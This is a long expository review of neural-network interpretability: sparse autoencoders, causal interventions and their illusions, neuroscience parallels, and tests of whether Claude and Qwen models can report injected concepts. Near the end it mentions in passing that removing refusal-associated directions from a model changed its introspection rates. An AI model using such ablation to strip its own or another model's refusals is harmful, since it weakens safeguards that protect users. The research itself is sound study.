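The differences in how often features occur partly explain how a reconstruction can be fairly good when most of the features are wrong. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all activity. An autoencoder that finds only those features therefore captures over half the activity, and it can approximate the rest with directions that match no true feature. Rarity is not the whole explanation, though. When the researchers made all 3,200 features equally common, TopK recovered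 99.9 per cent of them, but another design, BatchTopK, recovered just three while still explaining about 67 per cent of the variance.

### Partly random dictionaries

For real language models, researchers judge autoencoders by indirect measures, such as how well a description predicts a feature's activity. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an autoencoder must learn the right directions to score well on these measures. They trained ordinary autoencoders on patterns from Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and compared them with versions in which part of the autoencoder stayed at or near its random starting values. One version kept the directions fixed, and another kept the encoder's weights fixed. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting point stayed at 0.8 or more.

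| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from a feature's description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of detecting a given concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the last test, for example, the researchers altered features so that the model would place Paris in Japan but still answer that people in Paris speak French.

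In the soft-frozen version, which produced most of the close results, the directions start out random but can still change considerably through learning. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given concept, so turning it 37 degrees towards the concept raises their cosine similarity to about 0.6. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the share of variance explained fell to 0.57 and the score for changing facts fell to 0.55, although the accuracy for detecting concepts stayed at 0.69.

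This objection explains only part of the result. When directions could turn by no more than 18 degrees, the score for changing facts was still 0.68. Korznikov and colleagues also found that, while training an ordinary autoencoder, most of its directions had barely moved from their random starting points by the time it explained 0.80 of the variance, close to its final 0.86. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

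So a convincing description, or even a successful edit, is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own concepts. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method. Fully trained versions did usually score higher, and the difference was statistically significant in 20 of 30 comparisons on changing facts and 21 of 30 on detecting concepts.

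A stricter test can tell trained autoencoders from untrained ones. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used bird photographs that people had labelled with details such as belly pattern. They matched features to these labels, then used an image generator to change a single detail, such as turning a solid breast into a spotted one. If the matching was right, the features for "spotted" should switch on and those for "solid" should switch off. Trained autoencoders passed to varying degrees, while an untrained one scored close to zero. But an untrained autoencoder is a much weaker baseline than a partly random one, and the test works only for concepts that somebody has labelled.

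### Different runs, different lists

According to Barez and colleagues, two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights often share fewer than half of their features. They should share all of them if autoencoders find the network's own concepts. Common features with a clear meaning are more likely to recur than rare ones.

The amount of training data also affects which features an autoencoder learns, even when it barely affects how well the autoencoder reconstructs patterns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. An autoencoder trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed patterns almost as well as the one trained on 500 million, but only 29 per cent of its features closely matched the other's. With 5 million tokens, the figure was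 2 per cent.

Changing the size of the dictionary causes two further complications. In splitting, a feature from a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. A feature for the word "bank" may become one for investment banks and another for river banks, which is an improvement. In absorption, a general feature misses a case that a more specific feature covers. A feature for words that start with S may fail to activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" activates instead. Anyone using the general feature to detect such words would miss "short" without knowing why.

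### The atomic theory

In October 2026, Peng and colleagues replied that this variation is what we should expect if networks do have a single true list of features, which they call atomic features.

Peng and colleagues first proved that, under certain conditions, a network's patterns cannot have two equally good dictionaries. Suppose that M features, with at most K active at a time, describe the patterns exactly. Suppose also that the features' directions are far enough from cancelling one another out, and that every combination of K features occurs at many different strengths. Then no other dictionary with the same M and K describes the patterns exactly, and no dictionary can do so with fewer active features. A dictionary with fewer than M features must use at least 2K of them at once for some input.

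They illustrate the idea with a person who looks out of the window every day at a tree beside a sidewalk. The person might save effort by inventing the word "sidewalktree", which works as long as trees and sidewalks always appear together. But one day there is a tree with no sidewalk, and the person has to add the word "nosidewalk" and call it a "nosidewalk sidewalktree". The vocabulary now has two words, just as it would with "tree" and "sidewalk", but it takes both to describe a tree on its own. Describing a sidewalk without a tree would take a third word.

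Real autoencoders have far fewer entries than a complete list would need, so Peng and colleagues also studied dictionaries that are too small. They proved that, under similar conditions, such a dictionary still contains the most common atomic features, and that larger dictionaries keep these and add rarer ones. Two autoencoders could then disagree because each contains a different part of the same list. The researchers tested three predictions based on this result, using patterns from two embedding models and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

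- **Many features in small dictionaries should reappear in every larger one.** About 70 per cent of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in all five larger dictionaries. A match meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.
- **Dictionaries trained on different texts should share features.** Depending on the pair of text collections, 26 to 59 per cent of features matched. For principal components, the figure was usually close to zero and never above 15 per cent.
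- **Large dictionaries should contain both general features and their special cases.** On cities, species and the first letters of words, the dictionaries detected every level of the hierarchy best at one of the two largest sizes.

The third prediction is the most surprising, because it implies that a general feature lost to splitting should eventually return. Peng and colleagues give the example of a dictionary of features for pets. If it has room for one feature, the best choice is "pet". If it has room for two, the best choices are "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no feature is active for all pets. With room for three, it can have "pet", "dog" and "cat". They found a real case in features for the letter A. In the dictionary of 512 features, one feature detected 96 per cent of the cases that began with "ab". The best general feature for A detected 24 per cent of them in the dictionary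 of 2,048 and 95 per cent in the largest dictionary. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could have more features active at once, so it was probably caused more by the limit on active features than by the size of the dictionary.

### What would have refuted it

The first prediction would have been wrong if larger dictionaries had replaced nearly all the features of smaller ones with narrower features, as many researchers believed they did. It would have counted against the second if features from different text collections had overlapped no more than principal components did, and against the third if general features had never returned.

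The figures themselves are weaker support for the theory, because it predicts only that there will be "many" matches. If the second most common feature is a quarter as common as the first, the third a ninth as common, and so on, the theorem guarantees a number of recovered features on the order of the square root of the dictionary's size. For a dictionary of 4,096, that is around 64, up to an unknown constant, whereas Peng and colleagues found nearly 3,000 persistent features. The theory allows this result but does not explain why the number is so high. A cosine similarity of 0.7 is also a loose standard for calling two features the same, since it lets their directions differ by about 45 degrees, although such a match would almost never happen by chance in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

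A list could also be stable more because of the texts than because of the network. Thomas Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders produce features even for language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. Running the three tests on such a model would show how much of the stability comes from training. Peng and colleagues worked only with embedding models and suggest testing the layers inside a language model next. The tests also don't establish that the network uses any of the features.

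Klotz and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the advice to build larger dictionaries, but differences between the studies may explain this. With the TopK design, larger dictionaries matched the bird labels better up to 2,048 features, but their features responded less and less reliably when a single detail changed. Klotz and colleagues kept the number of active features at 32 in their main TopK experiments. Peng and colleagues, whose theory implies that too tight a limit distorts the features, raised it from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew. The two teams also studied different kinds of network, and the largest dictionary in the bird study was the size of a small one in Peng and colleagues' study.

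### Concepts that curve

A different explanation for unstable lists is that some concepts are represented as curves or surfaces, called manifolds, rather than as directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined how the language model Llama 3.1 8B represents concepts that vary gradually. The patterns for the days of the week lie around a ring, with Wednesday next to Thursday and Sunday next to Monday. Colours lie on a curved surface, with hue changing around it and lightness changing across it.

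When a network arranges a concept in a ring, there may be no single correct list of features. For example, a network might arrange the days of the year evenly around a ring in two dimensions. An autoencoder could describe every point exactly with four features, pointing up, right, down and left, using at most two at once. We might name them after the dates where they peak, the start of January, April, July and October. If we turn all four directions by 45 degrees, they describe the ring just as well but peak in the middle of February, May, August and November. Two training runs could easily produce these two different sets. Both would be correct, but neither would include the concept itself, which is the time of year. The uniqueness theorem doesn't apply here because opposite directions, such as January and July, cancel each other out.

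Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways for an autoencoder to represent a curve. It can use a small group of features that are all active together and whose strengths locate a point on the curve, or it can use a separate feature for each stretch of the curve. They trained five designs of autoencoder on the model and found a messy mixture, with many overlapping features for each curve. In the case of calendar years, some features covered a decade, while others were active only for years ending in a particular digit. A researcher could label one of these digit features accurately without noticing that it was part of a timeline.

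To find the curves, the team grouped features by when they are active. They fitted a statistical model that gives each pair of features a number, positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. The model adjusts for how often each feature is active and for the influence of all the other features. Features that were strongly linked, positively or negatively, went into the same group. This recovered the surfaces for temperature and colour without using labels. Grouping features by the similarity of their directions, which earlier researchers had tried, worked poorly.

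Peng and colleagues reply that features with fixed directions can combine to produce curves. If the "January" feature fades as the "February" feature grows, their combined pattern traces a curve. Peng's team found small sets of features that reproduce the curves for dates and colours, so a curve in the activity does not refute the linear hypothesis. But a researcher who finds a curve still doesn't know which few of the 131,072 features belong together, and without that information can't see the most important thing about such concepts in a list of directions.

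### Features without a name

Bhalla and colleagues' search also found a surface that nobody had been looking for. Position on it depends on how much measurement error or imprecision a scientific text describes, which the team summed up as "epistemic uncertainty". They present such findings as hypotheses for further testing.

Some features are harder to name because they are associated with an operation rather than a topic. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 2B strings of random words in which a sequence occurred twice. After the second occurrence, the model had to supply the word that had followed the first. Only four or five features, depending on the autoencoder, met the team's criteria for association with this kind of copying. The team calls such features "pointer-like", after the programming term for a value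 that holds the location of another value. The texts that activate them may have no subject in common, so a description based on subject matter will be wrong or uninformative.

Pointer-like features are also hard to name by their effects. When Hoang and colleagues removed one in many contexts, the model's output mostly changed in inconsistent ways, as expected if the feature helps to copy whichever word the context supplies. Features linked to facts, such as which country a city is in, had more consistent effects, but even these seldom pushed the output in the same direction each time.

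People can still describe the copying operation, even if they have no word for it. A network might also make distinctions that no person has made. Peng and colleagues offer a reason to expect few of these. Human languages are under pressure to describe many situations with few words, and unrelated languages have arrived at many of the same concepts, such as "river", "red" and "to drink". The researchers suggest that networks under the same pressure might arrive at them too. They found about 11,000 features that were active on much the same texts in both of their embedding models, including one for mechanical bearings and one for trade tariffs. But that is only about 8 per cent of the features in each model's largest dictionary, and their uniqueness theorem compares different descriptions of one network, not the concepts of two networks or of a network and a person.

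The usual naming procedure is badly suited to finding concepts that have no name. A language model asked to describe a feature will always write something, and if no word fits, it will probably choose a familiar concept that overlaps with the right one. If that description predicts the feature's activity poorly, the low score doesn't show whether the feature is noise, a fragment of a curve, or a concept without a name. Klotz and colleagues' test has the opposite problem, because it gives no credit to a feature that matches none of the existing labels, even if the feature is real.

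Researchers could follow McDermott's advice and label such a feature with a code like G0034. They could then show people examples that activate it and test whether those people learn to sort new examples correctly, as children learn many words before anyone defines them. If people succeeded, the feature would stand for something they can recognise, and they could invent a word for it afterwards.

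## Changing the activity and watching the behaviour

A feature that people can recognise may still have no effect on the network's output. Suppose two units both become active whenever a picture contains a dog, but only the second is connected to the output for "dog". Recordings of the two would look the same, and a probe trained on either would score perfectly. Switching off the first unit would leave the network's answers unchanged, while switching off the second would stop it answering "dog". *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows this formally with a simple network in which a probe finds information that plays no part in producing the output.

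An intervention can distinguish the two units because the experimenter, rather than the picture, sets the activity. Ordinarily, a dog in the picture causes both the unit's activity and the answer, so the two occur together whether or not one affects the other. When the experimenter changes the activity at random, it no longer shares a cause with the answer. If the answer then changes too, the activity must have affected it. Doctors use the same reasoning when they toss a coin to decide which patients receive a drug. But use is only one of the four conditions, and several readings of the same pattern can remain possible after a successful intervention.

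### Stimulating motion-sensitive cells

In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome tested whether monkeys use the activity of cells in the motion area V5 to judge which way things move. The monkeys watched a cloud of dots, some moving together and the rest at random. They reported the overall direction by looking at one of two targets, and received a drink for a correct answer.

Each cell in V5 (also called MT) fires most for motion in one direction, and neighbouring cells tend to prefer the same one. *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of stimulation studies, describes how researchers first used recordings to find the preferred direction of a cluster of cells. Then, on a random half of the trials, they passed a weak current through the electrode while the dots were moving.

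The current significantly shifted the monkeys' judgements in 30 of 62 experiments, and in 29 of those 30 the shift was towards the stimulated cells' preferred direction. If the current had shifted judgements in either direction at random, a result this lopsided would occur about once in 35 million times. The researchers had predicted the direction of each shift from recordings alone. These results support reading the activity as "motion in this direction". That reading also meets the condition of possible error, since a monkey could report upward motion when most of the coherent dots were moving down.

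The result doesn't establish whether the current changed what the monkeys saw or only what they decided. A monkey would look at the upper target if the dots seemed to rise, but also if it saw nothing unusual and merely felt inclined to choose that target.

*Perceptual "Read-Out" of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* points out that most cells in the area also respond to binocular disparity, the small difference between the two eyes' images that indicates depth. Activity at one site could therefore mean either "moving up" or "moving up, close by". In that study, stimulation at sites without a depth preference strongly biased the direction judgements of two of three monkeys, while stimulation at sites with a depth preference had little or no effect on them. Cells at both kinds of site carried information about direction, but these two monkeys apparently made little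 use of the cells that also signalled depth.

### A mouse that feared the wrong cage

A mouse that receives an electric shock in an unfamiliar cage later freezes when it returns there, as *Revolutions in Neuroscience* explains. Researchers use the freezing as a measure of fear. In 2013 Steve Ramirez, Xu Liu, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues made mice fear a cage where they had never been shocked.

Their method relied on a gene called c-fos, which recently active nerve cells switch on. In specially engineered mice, the gene's activity also made the cells produce a protein that causes them to fire in blue light. A drug in the food prevented this tagging except during a period the researchers chose. The experiment then had three steps:

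1. The mice explored cage A, where nothing unpleasant happened, and the researchers tagged the cells that were active in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus.
2. The next day, the mice received shocks in a different cage, B, while light made the tagged cells fire.
3. The mice returned to cage A, where they froze more than control mice did. They did not freeze more in a third cage.

The simplest reading is that the tagged cells' activity stood for cage A, so when the light reactivated those cells in cage B, the mice associated the shocks with cage A. If the procedure had only made the mice more fearful in general, they should also have frozen more in the third cage.

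An earlier experiment from the same laboratory supports this reading. According to *Neurophotonics Approaches for the Study of Pattern Separation*, reactivating cells that had been active while mice learned a real fear was enough to make the mice freeze. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014) presents the two experiments as steps in one programme of tagging the cells of a memory, reactivating them to produce recall, and then attaching something new to the recalled memory.

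But the mice may have learned to fear a mixture of A and B. *Role of Immediate-Early Genes in Synaptic Plasticity and Neuronal Ensembles* calls the result a "hybrid" memory. In a similar experiment in 2012, Aleena Garner and colleagues reactivated tagged cells with a drug that acted across much of the brain. Their mice recalled the fear fully only when they were in the shock cage and the drug was active. If Ramirez's mice had also stored a mixture, they would have frozen in cage A because it matched part of that mixture.

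It is also possible that the tagged cells work like an entry in a library catalogue, which helps a reader find a book without containing its text. Firing them would then reactivate patterns elsewhere in the brain that represent cage A's smell, floor and walls. The mice would behave the same way whether the tagged cells encoded these details themselves or only reactivated the cells that do.

*Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (2026) notes that the method created a false memory with cells from the dentate gyrus but not with cells from CA1, another part of the hippocampus. One likely reason is that two cages activate largely different cells in the dentate gyrus but many of the same cells in CA1. If so, the tagged CA1 cells could not stand for one particular cage, even though they had been active in that cage as reliably as the dentate gyrus cells.

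### The Donkey Kong transistors

In a lesion study, the researcher removes activity instead of adding it, by damaging or silencing a part and observing which abilities are lost. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried this on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers already understood. It powered the Apple I computer, and a nearly identical version ran Atari's game console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected, which made it possible to simulate the whole chip.

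Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time in the simulated chip and checked whether it could still draw the first picture of each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be off by one.) The chip has no part for Donkey Kong, because its transistors make up general-purpose circuits, such as adders, that every program uses. Yet by the usual logic of lesion studies, some of the 186 transistors would count as specific to Donkey Kong.

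A faulty adder can still stop one game without affecting another. Suppose disabling one transistor makes an adder always carry a 1 out of the lowest column. In binary, 3 plus 1 is 11 plus 01, which requires that carry anyway, so the answer is correct. But 2 plus 1 is 10 plus 01, which requires no carry, so the faulty adder gives 5. If one game adds 3 and 1 while starting up and another adds 2 and 1, only the second will fail. The transistor would be necessary for that game, but its function is to help compute the carry.

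Two details of the method make the label "Donkey Kong transistor" even less reliable. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor by forcing it permanently on, so some games may have failed because of a wrong signal rather than a missing one. They also tested only three games, and a transistor that mattered only to Donkey Kong among these might matter to hundreds of others, just as a cell that responds to one of ninety pictures may respond to many things outside the set. The 1,565 transistors that seemed to do nothing might be essential to some other program.

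Recordings were misleading in the same way. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, but none of those they examined had any direct role in setting that brightness.

Jonas and Kording accept that large brains have far more specialised parts than this chip. But the same mistake can still arise in a brain, because it depends only on testing a part with whole tasks that each involve many operations. To avoid it, they suggest having the chip repeat a single operation, such as an addition, and then disabling transistors to find out which ones help with adding.

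### Copying activity from one run into another

Removing activity tests whether it matters, but is an imprecise way to find out what it means. Williams and colleagues mention Harding's argument that one common method of erasing information from language models cannot distinguish the intended content from other content that accompanies it. Replacing the activity with activity from another occasion is more informative, because the reading then has to predict which new answer the network will give.

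Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. They explain it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the result at some location, and then adds the third. For the input 1, 2, 3 the network outputs 6, and for 4, 5, 6 it outputs 15. The experimenter runs the network on 1, 2, 3 again, but replaces the activity at the supposed storage location with the activity recorded there during the run on 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, that location now contains 4 + 5 = 9. The network then adds the 3 from the current input, so the output should be 12.

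Other hypotheses about the store predict other answers:

| What the location stores | Answer after copying from 4, 5, 6 | Answer after copying from 4, 7, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| The first number | 9 | 9 |
| The second number | 9 | 11 |
| The third number | 9 | 8 |
| The sum of the first two | 12 | 14 |
| The sum of all three | 15 | 16 |

An answer of 12 therefore rules out all the other readings. An answer of 9 would show that the location stores one of the three numbers but not which, because each number in 4, 5, 6 is 3 larger than its counterpart in 1, 2, 3. Copying from 4, 7, 5 instead would show which number it stores. An interchange intervention can test specificity as well as use, provided the experimenter chooses inputs for which the rival readings predict different answers.

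Swaps of this kind can't show whether the location stores the sum of the first two numbers or stores them separately for the network to add later, because copying both numbers would also give 12. To rule out separate storage, the experimenter has to copy only part of the location's activity. If copying some part gives 9, the two numbers are probably still separate.

If the network gives the predicted answer for every pair of inputs, and the location for the third number passes the same test, the simple procedure is a causal abstraction of the network. Changing a step in the procedure then has the same effect on the answer as making the matching change to the network's activity. Three numbers from 0 to 9 give a thousand possible inputs and a million ordered pairs to check. Real networks rarely pass every time, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share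 of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, using pairs such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". A version of the language model BERT was right on 88 per cent of new pairs, and an older type of network on 46 per cent. A logician might solve such problems by first comparing matching phrases, such as the two objects, and then combining the results. The swaps showed that BERT partly followed this procedure, but revealed no sign of it in the weaker network. Both networks had been almost perfect on their training examples, so the internal difference was associated with accuracy on new pairs.

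### Copying a single direction

A stored value may be spread over many units that also do other things. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a general theory of the method, covers this case by translating the units' activity into a new set of variables, swapping some of those, and translating back. The simplest version copies only a pattern's score along one direction. If the direction has length 1, the new pattern is

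new pattern = old pattern + (other run's score − old score) × direction

and everything at right angles to the direction stays the same. Researchers usually find the direction by training. A search program adjusts it until as many swaps as possible produce the predicted answers.

Such interventions can show much more than a probe. Williams and colleagues note that after critics showed that truth probes fail on new kinds of sentence, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark built better sets of sentences and intervened on the directions they found to check that the model's outputs depended on them. But a search for directions that change the answer can also find one that the network does not normally use.

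### Waking a dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a tiny network whose output equals its input. Of its three middle units, the first and third copy the input, and the second is always zero. The output is twice the second unit's activity plus the third's, and the first unit is not connected to the output. For an input of 1, the middle pattern is (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1.

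The direction with weights (0.71, 0.71, 0) lies halfway between the first unit and the second. The pattern for an input of 5 is (5, 0, 5), which scores 3.54 along this direction, while the pattern for an input of 1 is (1, 0, 1), which scores 0.71. Copying the score from the run with 5 into the run with 1 means adding 2.83 times the direction, which gives the pattern (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if the network stored its input along this direction.

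In a normal run, no information passes from input to output through these two units, because the first differs between the two runs but affects nothing, and the second can affect the output but never changes. The swap used the difference in the first unit to activate the second, which made a dormant pathway active.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Its task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John arrived, John gave some milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". To produce this answer, the model uses information about whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers looked for a direction that encodes this information in two places. One was a block of units in a middle layer that, according to earlier work, hardly contributes to the task. The other was the residual stream, the running pattern of activity for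 each word, which every layer adds its results to.

| What the researchers copied | Fall in the preference for the right name | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| All activity in the block of units | −8% | 0% |
| The direction found in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
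| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of 100 per cent would mean that, on average, the model favoured neither name. Copying the whole block made the right name slightly more likely, but copying one direction within it removed nearly half of the model's preference for that name. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers left out the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect.

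Such illusions are probably common in these blocks. This block has 3,072 units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity affect nothing later. A search can easily find one of these dimensions that differs between two runs and combine it with a dormant one. Makelov and colleagues suggest that the same effect explains why researchers can change a fact in a language model by editing a layer that does not seem to store it.

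Light and electric current could produce the same illusion in a brain, since they make cells fire in ways that may never occur naturally. *Role of Immediate-Early Genes* says it remains unclear whether artificial reactivation involves the same memory content as natural recall. Silencing cells during natural recall is a useful complement because it opens no new pathway. According to *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, Christine Denny and colleagues silenced tagged cells in the dentate gyrus this way, which weakened the mice's fear.

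### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the check for a disconnected part also rules out good directions. In the tiny network, the third unit carries the number. But its direction, (0, 0, 1), has a disconnected part too, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which can be added to any pattern without changing the output. If we copy only along the rest of the direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2), the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would classify the third unit as an illusion.

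That calculation leaves the shortened direction at length 0.45. Makelov and colleagues define a swap for directions of length 1. With that length the output is 5, so the third unit passes, but the illusory direction passes too. Because the network has only one output, it has only one connected direction, and both directions reduce to it once we remove their disconnected parts. We therefore can't use the tiny network to tell whether the check works. In GPT-2, where hundreds of dimensions can affect later layers, the check gave very different results for the two directions in the table.

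Wu and colleagues also thought there was little to explain in GPT-2. The model is right about 92 per cent of the time on this task, so they considered a direction that switches 4.2 per cent of answers a failure to find anything. They argued that the fall in preference can mislead, because a drop in probability from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent counts as a fall of about half without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several parts of a model often contribute to one answer. Three parts that each removed half of the preference would together reverse it, even if none could do so alone.

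The two teams agreed about the data. In their own search, Wu and colleagues switched 70 per cent of answers using a direction in the residual stream and 4 per cent using one in the block. Their more important criticism was of a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues searched for a separate direction for each pair of facts. Such a direction has to work only for the pair used to find it. Wu and colleagues argued that researchers should fit a direction to many examples and test it on others.

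In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), Satchel Grant and colleagues reported that common interventions often push activity outside the range that normal inputs produce. Some of these departures are harmless because later layers ignore them, but others activate hidden pathways. Grant's team adapted a training method to keep the altered patterns closer to natural ones.

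### Any algorithm in any network

All these swaps translate activity into the terms of the hypothesis and back again. In July 2025 Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the translation can be any reversible function, however complicated, the test rules out almost nothing. Every algorithm that solves a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, for swaps of the kind described above. The proof makes five assumptions:

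- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as sentences can.
- No two inputs produce the same activity pattern in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some pattern that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and units to give each step of the algorithm its own place in the right order, with a unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

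These are mild assumptions. Sutter and colleagues proved that the second almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. They acknowledge that the third can fail in theory, though language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs in practice.

Suppose the adding network really adds the second and third numbers first and never computes the sum of the first two. Every input still has its own pattern in the middle of the network, so a complicated enough translation can map the pattern for 1, 2, 3 to the label "sum of the first two: 3". After a swap changes the label to 9, the translation has to turn the new description back into a pattern. Some pattern leads to the expected answer, 12, and the translation can be built to produce it. The network then passes the test only because of how the translation was built. Putnam's argument about the rock depended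 on a similar freedom to define states after the fact, and here even a causal test doesn't remove that freedom.

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such translations can be learned in practice. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences like the one about Mary and John. They hypothesised that the model stores whether the names recur in the same order and uses this to choose its answer. Even when the models had random weights and could not do the task, the swaps produced the predicted answers 100 per cent of the time. On a simpler task, checking whether two pairs of items matched, a small random network reached over 80 per cent. Random networks do not meet the fifth assumption, so the problem also arises in cases the theorem does not cover.

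### Which matches to believe

The most obvious remedy is to allow only simple translations, such as the linear ones (weighted sums) researchers normally use. In the largest Pythia model, linear translations scored almost perfectly only once the model was fully trained, and their scores roughly followed the model's own ability. A complex translation scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. This favours linear translations, but they sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also have done part of the task.

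But limiting translations to weighted sums assumes that the network stores information in that form. On the matching task, linear translations worked less well in the small network's third layer than in earlier ones, while a complex translation worked almost perfectly in all three. The network may have stored the information in a more complicated form by the third layer, or the complex translation may have computed it. The dilemma in the paper's title is that researchers can miss what the network does if the limit is strict, and credit it with something it doesn't do if the limit is loose. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear translations when researchers have independent reason to expect linear storage. Otherwise, they see no alternative to weighing a translation's accuracy against its complexity, as researchers do with probes.

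An untrained network is a useful control, because a translation that succeeds equally well on random weights is weak evidence of what training has produced. This control is the counterpart of Hewitt and Liang's random labels. Sutter and colleagues note that Aryaman Arora and colleagues had already applied such controls to interventions in 2024.

Finding several matches is not always a problem. Williams and colleagues argue that a network need not have one true decomposition, since biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells and molecules. Two algorithms could both describe a network correctly at different levels of detail. That argument does not apply to the random networks, because they could not do the task at any level.

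Generalisation provides a stronger test, if the new cases differ enough from the old. The translations for random networks worked on sentences not used to fit them, as long as the names were familiar. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for fitting and another for testing, the accuracy fell sharply. A translation that has memorised how particular names affect the activity has no basis for predicting the effects of new ones. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Thomas Icard likewise argue that questions about what a network computes are best studied together with generalisation and prediction.

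For the adding network, researchers could fit the translation using only numbers from 0 to 5, then copy the store from a run on 8, 9, 7 into the run on 1, 2, 3. The hypothesis predicts an answer of 20 (8 + 9 + 3). A translation that was only a lookup table of inputs and their patterns would have no entry for 8, 9, 7.

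## Matching a language model's reports to its internal activity

In the tests so far, the researcher supplied the reading of the network's activity. A language model can also supply one when asked what it is thinking about. But language models learned to talk about thoughts from human-written text, so they can give a plausible answer that has nothing to do with their activity. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) notes that models sometimes misdescribe how they do their own calculations. To check a report, an experimenter has to know what the activity was, either by measuring it or by planting it.

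### Planting a concept

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted concepts into the company's Claude models. To make a pattern for "all caps", Lindsey recorded a model's activity on text in capital letters and subtracted its activity on a control text. Lindsey then added this difference to the activity in the model's residual stream, a step called concept injection. Finally, Lindsey asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it noticed one that seemed related to loudness or shouting.

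With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time. The value of such a report also depends on how often the model reports an injected thought when there is none. In a similar test in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the model is told that half of the trials will contain an injection. Suppose a model with a 20 per cent success rate goes through 100 such trials and never raises a false alarm. It gives ten correct reports, but 40 of the other 90 trials also contain an injection. A report is then good evidence of an injection, but the lack of a report is very weak evidence that there wasn't one. Frequent false alarms would make the reports much weaker evidence.

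A correct report can be shallow. If an experimenter stimulates units that push a model towards the word "love" and asks what it is thinking about, the model may begin "I am thinking about" and continue with "love" only because the stimulation made that word likely. Lindsey therefore first asked the model whether there was an injected thought. A push towards "shouting" does not by itself make "yes" more likely, so some further step must connect the injected activity to the answer. The model also answered before it had written anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred the concept from its own text. Lindsey accepts that this is only indirect evidence that the model represents its own state. Other details in the answers, such as a description of the thought as "overly intense", may be invented.

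### Noticing that something is odd

*Latent Introspection* (2026) repeated the main result in Qwen-32B, a model that anyone can download. The experimenters injected a concept while the model processed the first part of the conversation and stopped before it answered. Signs of detection appeared in the middle layers and faded in the last ones, so a model's answers may understate what its activity contains. The paper also cites an experiment in which removing directions associated with refusing requests raised the detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and the false alarm rate from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

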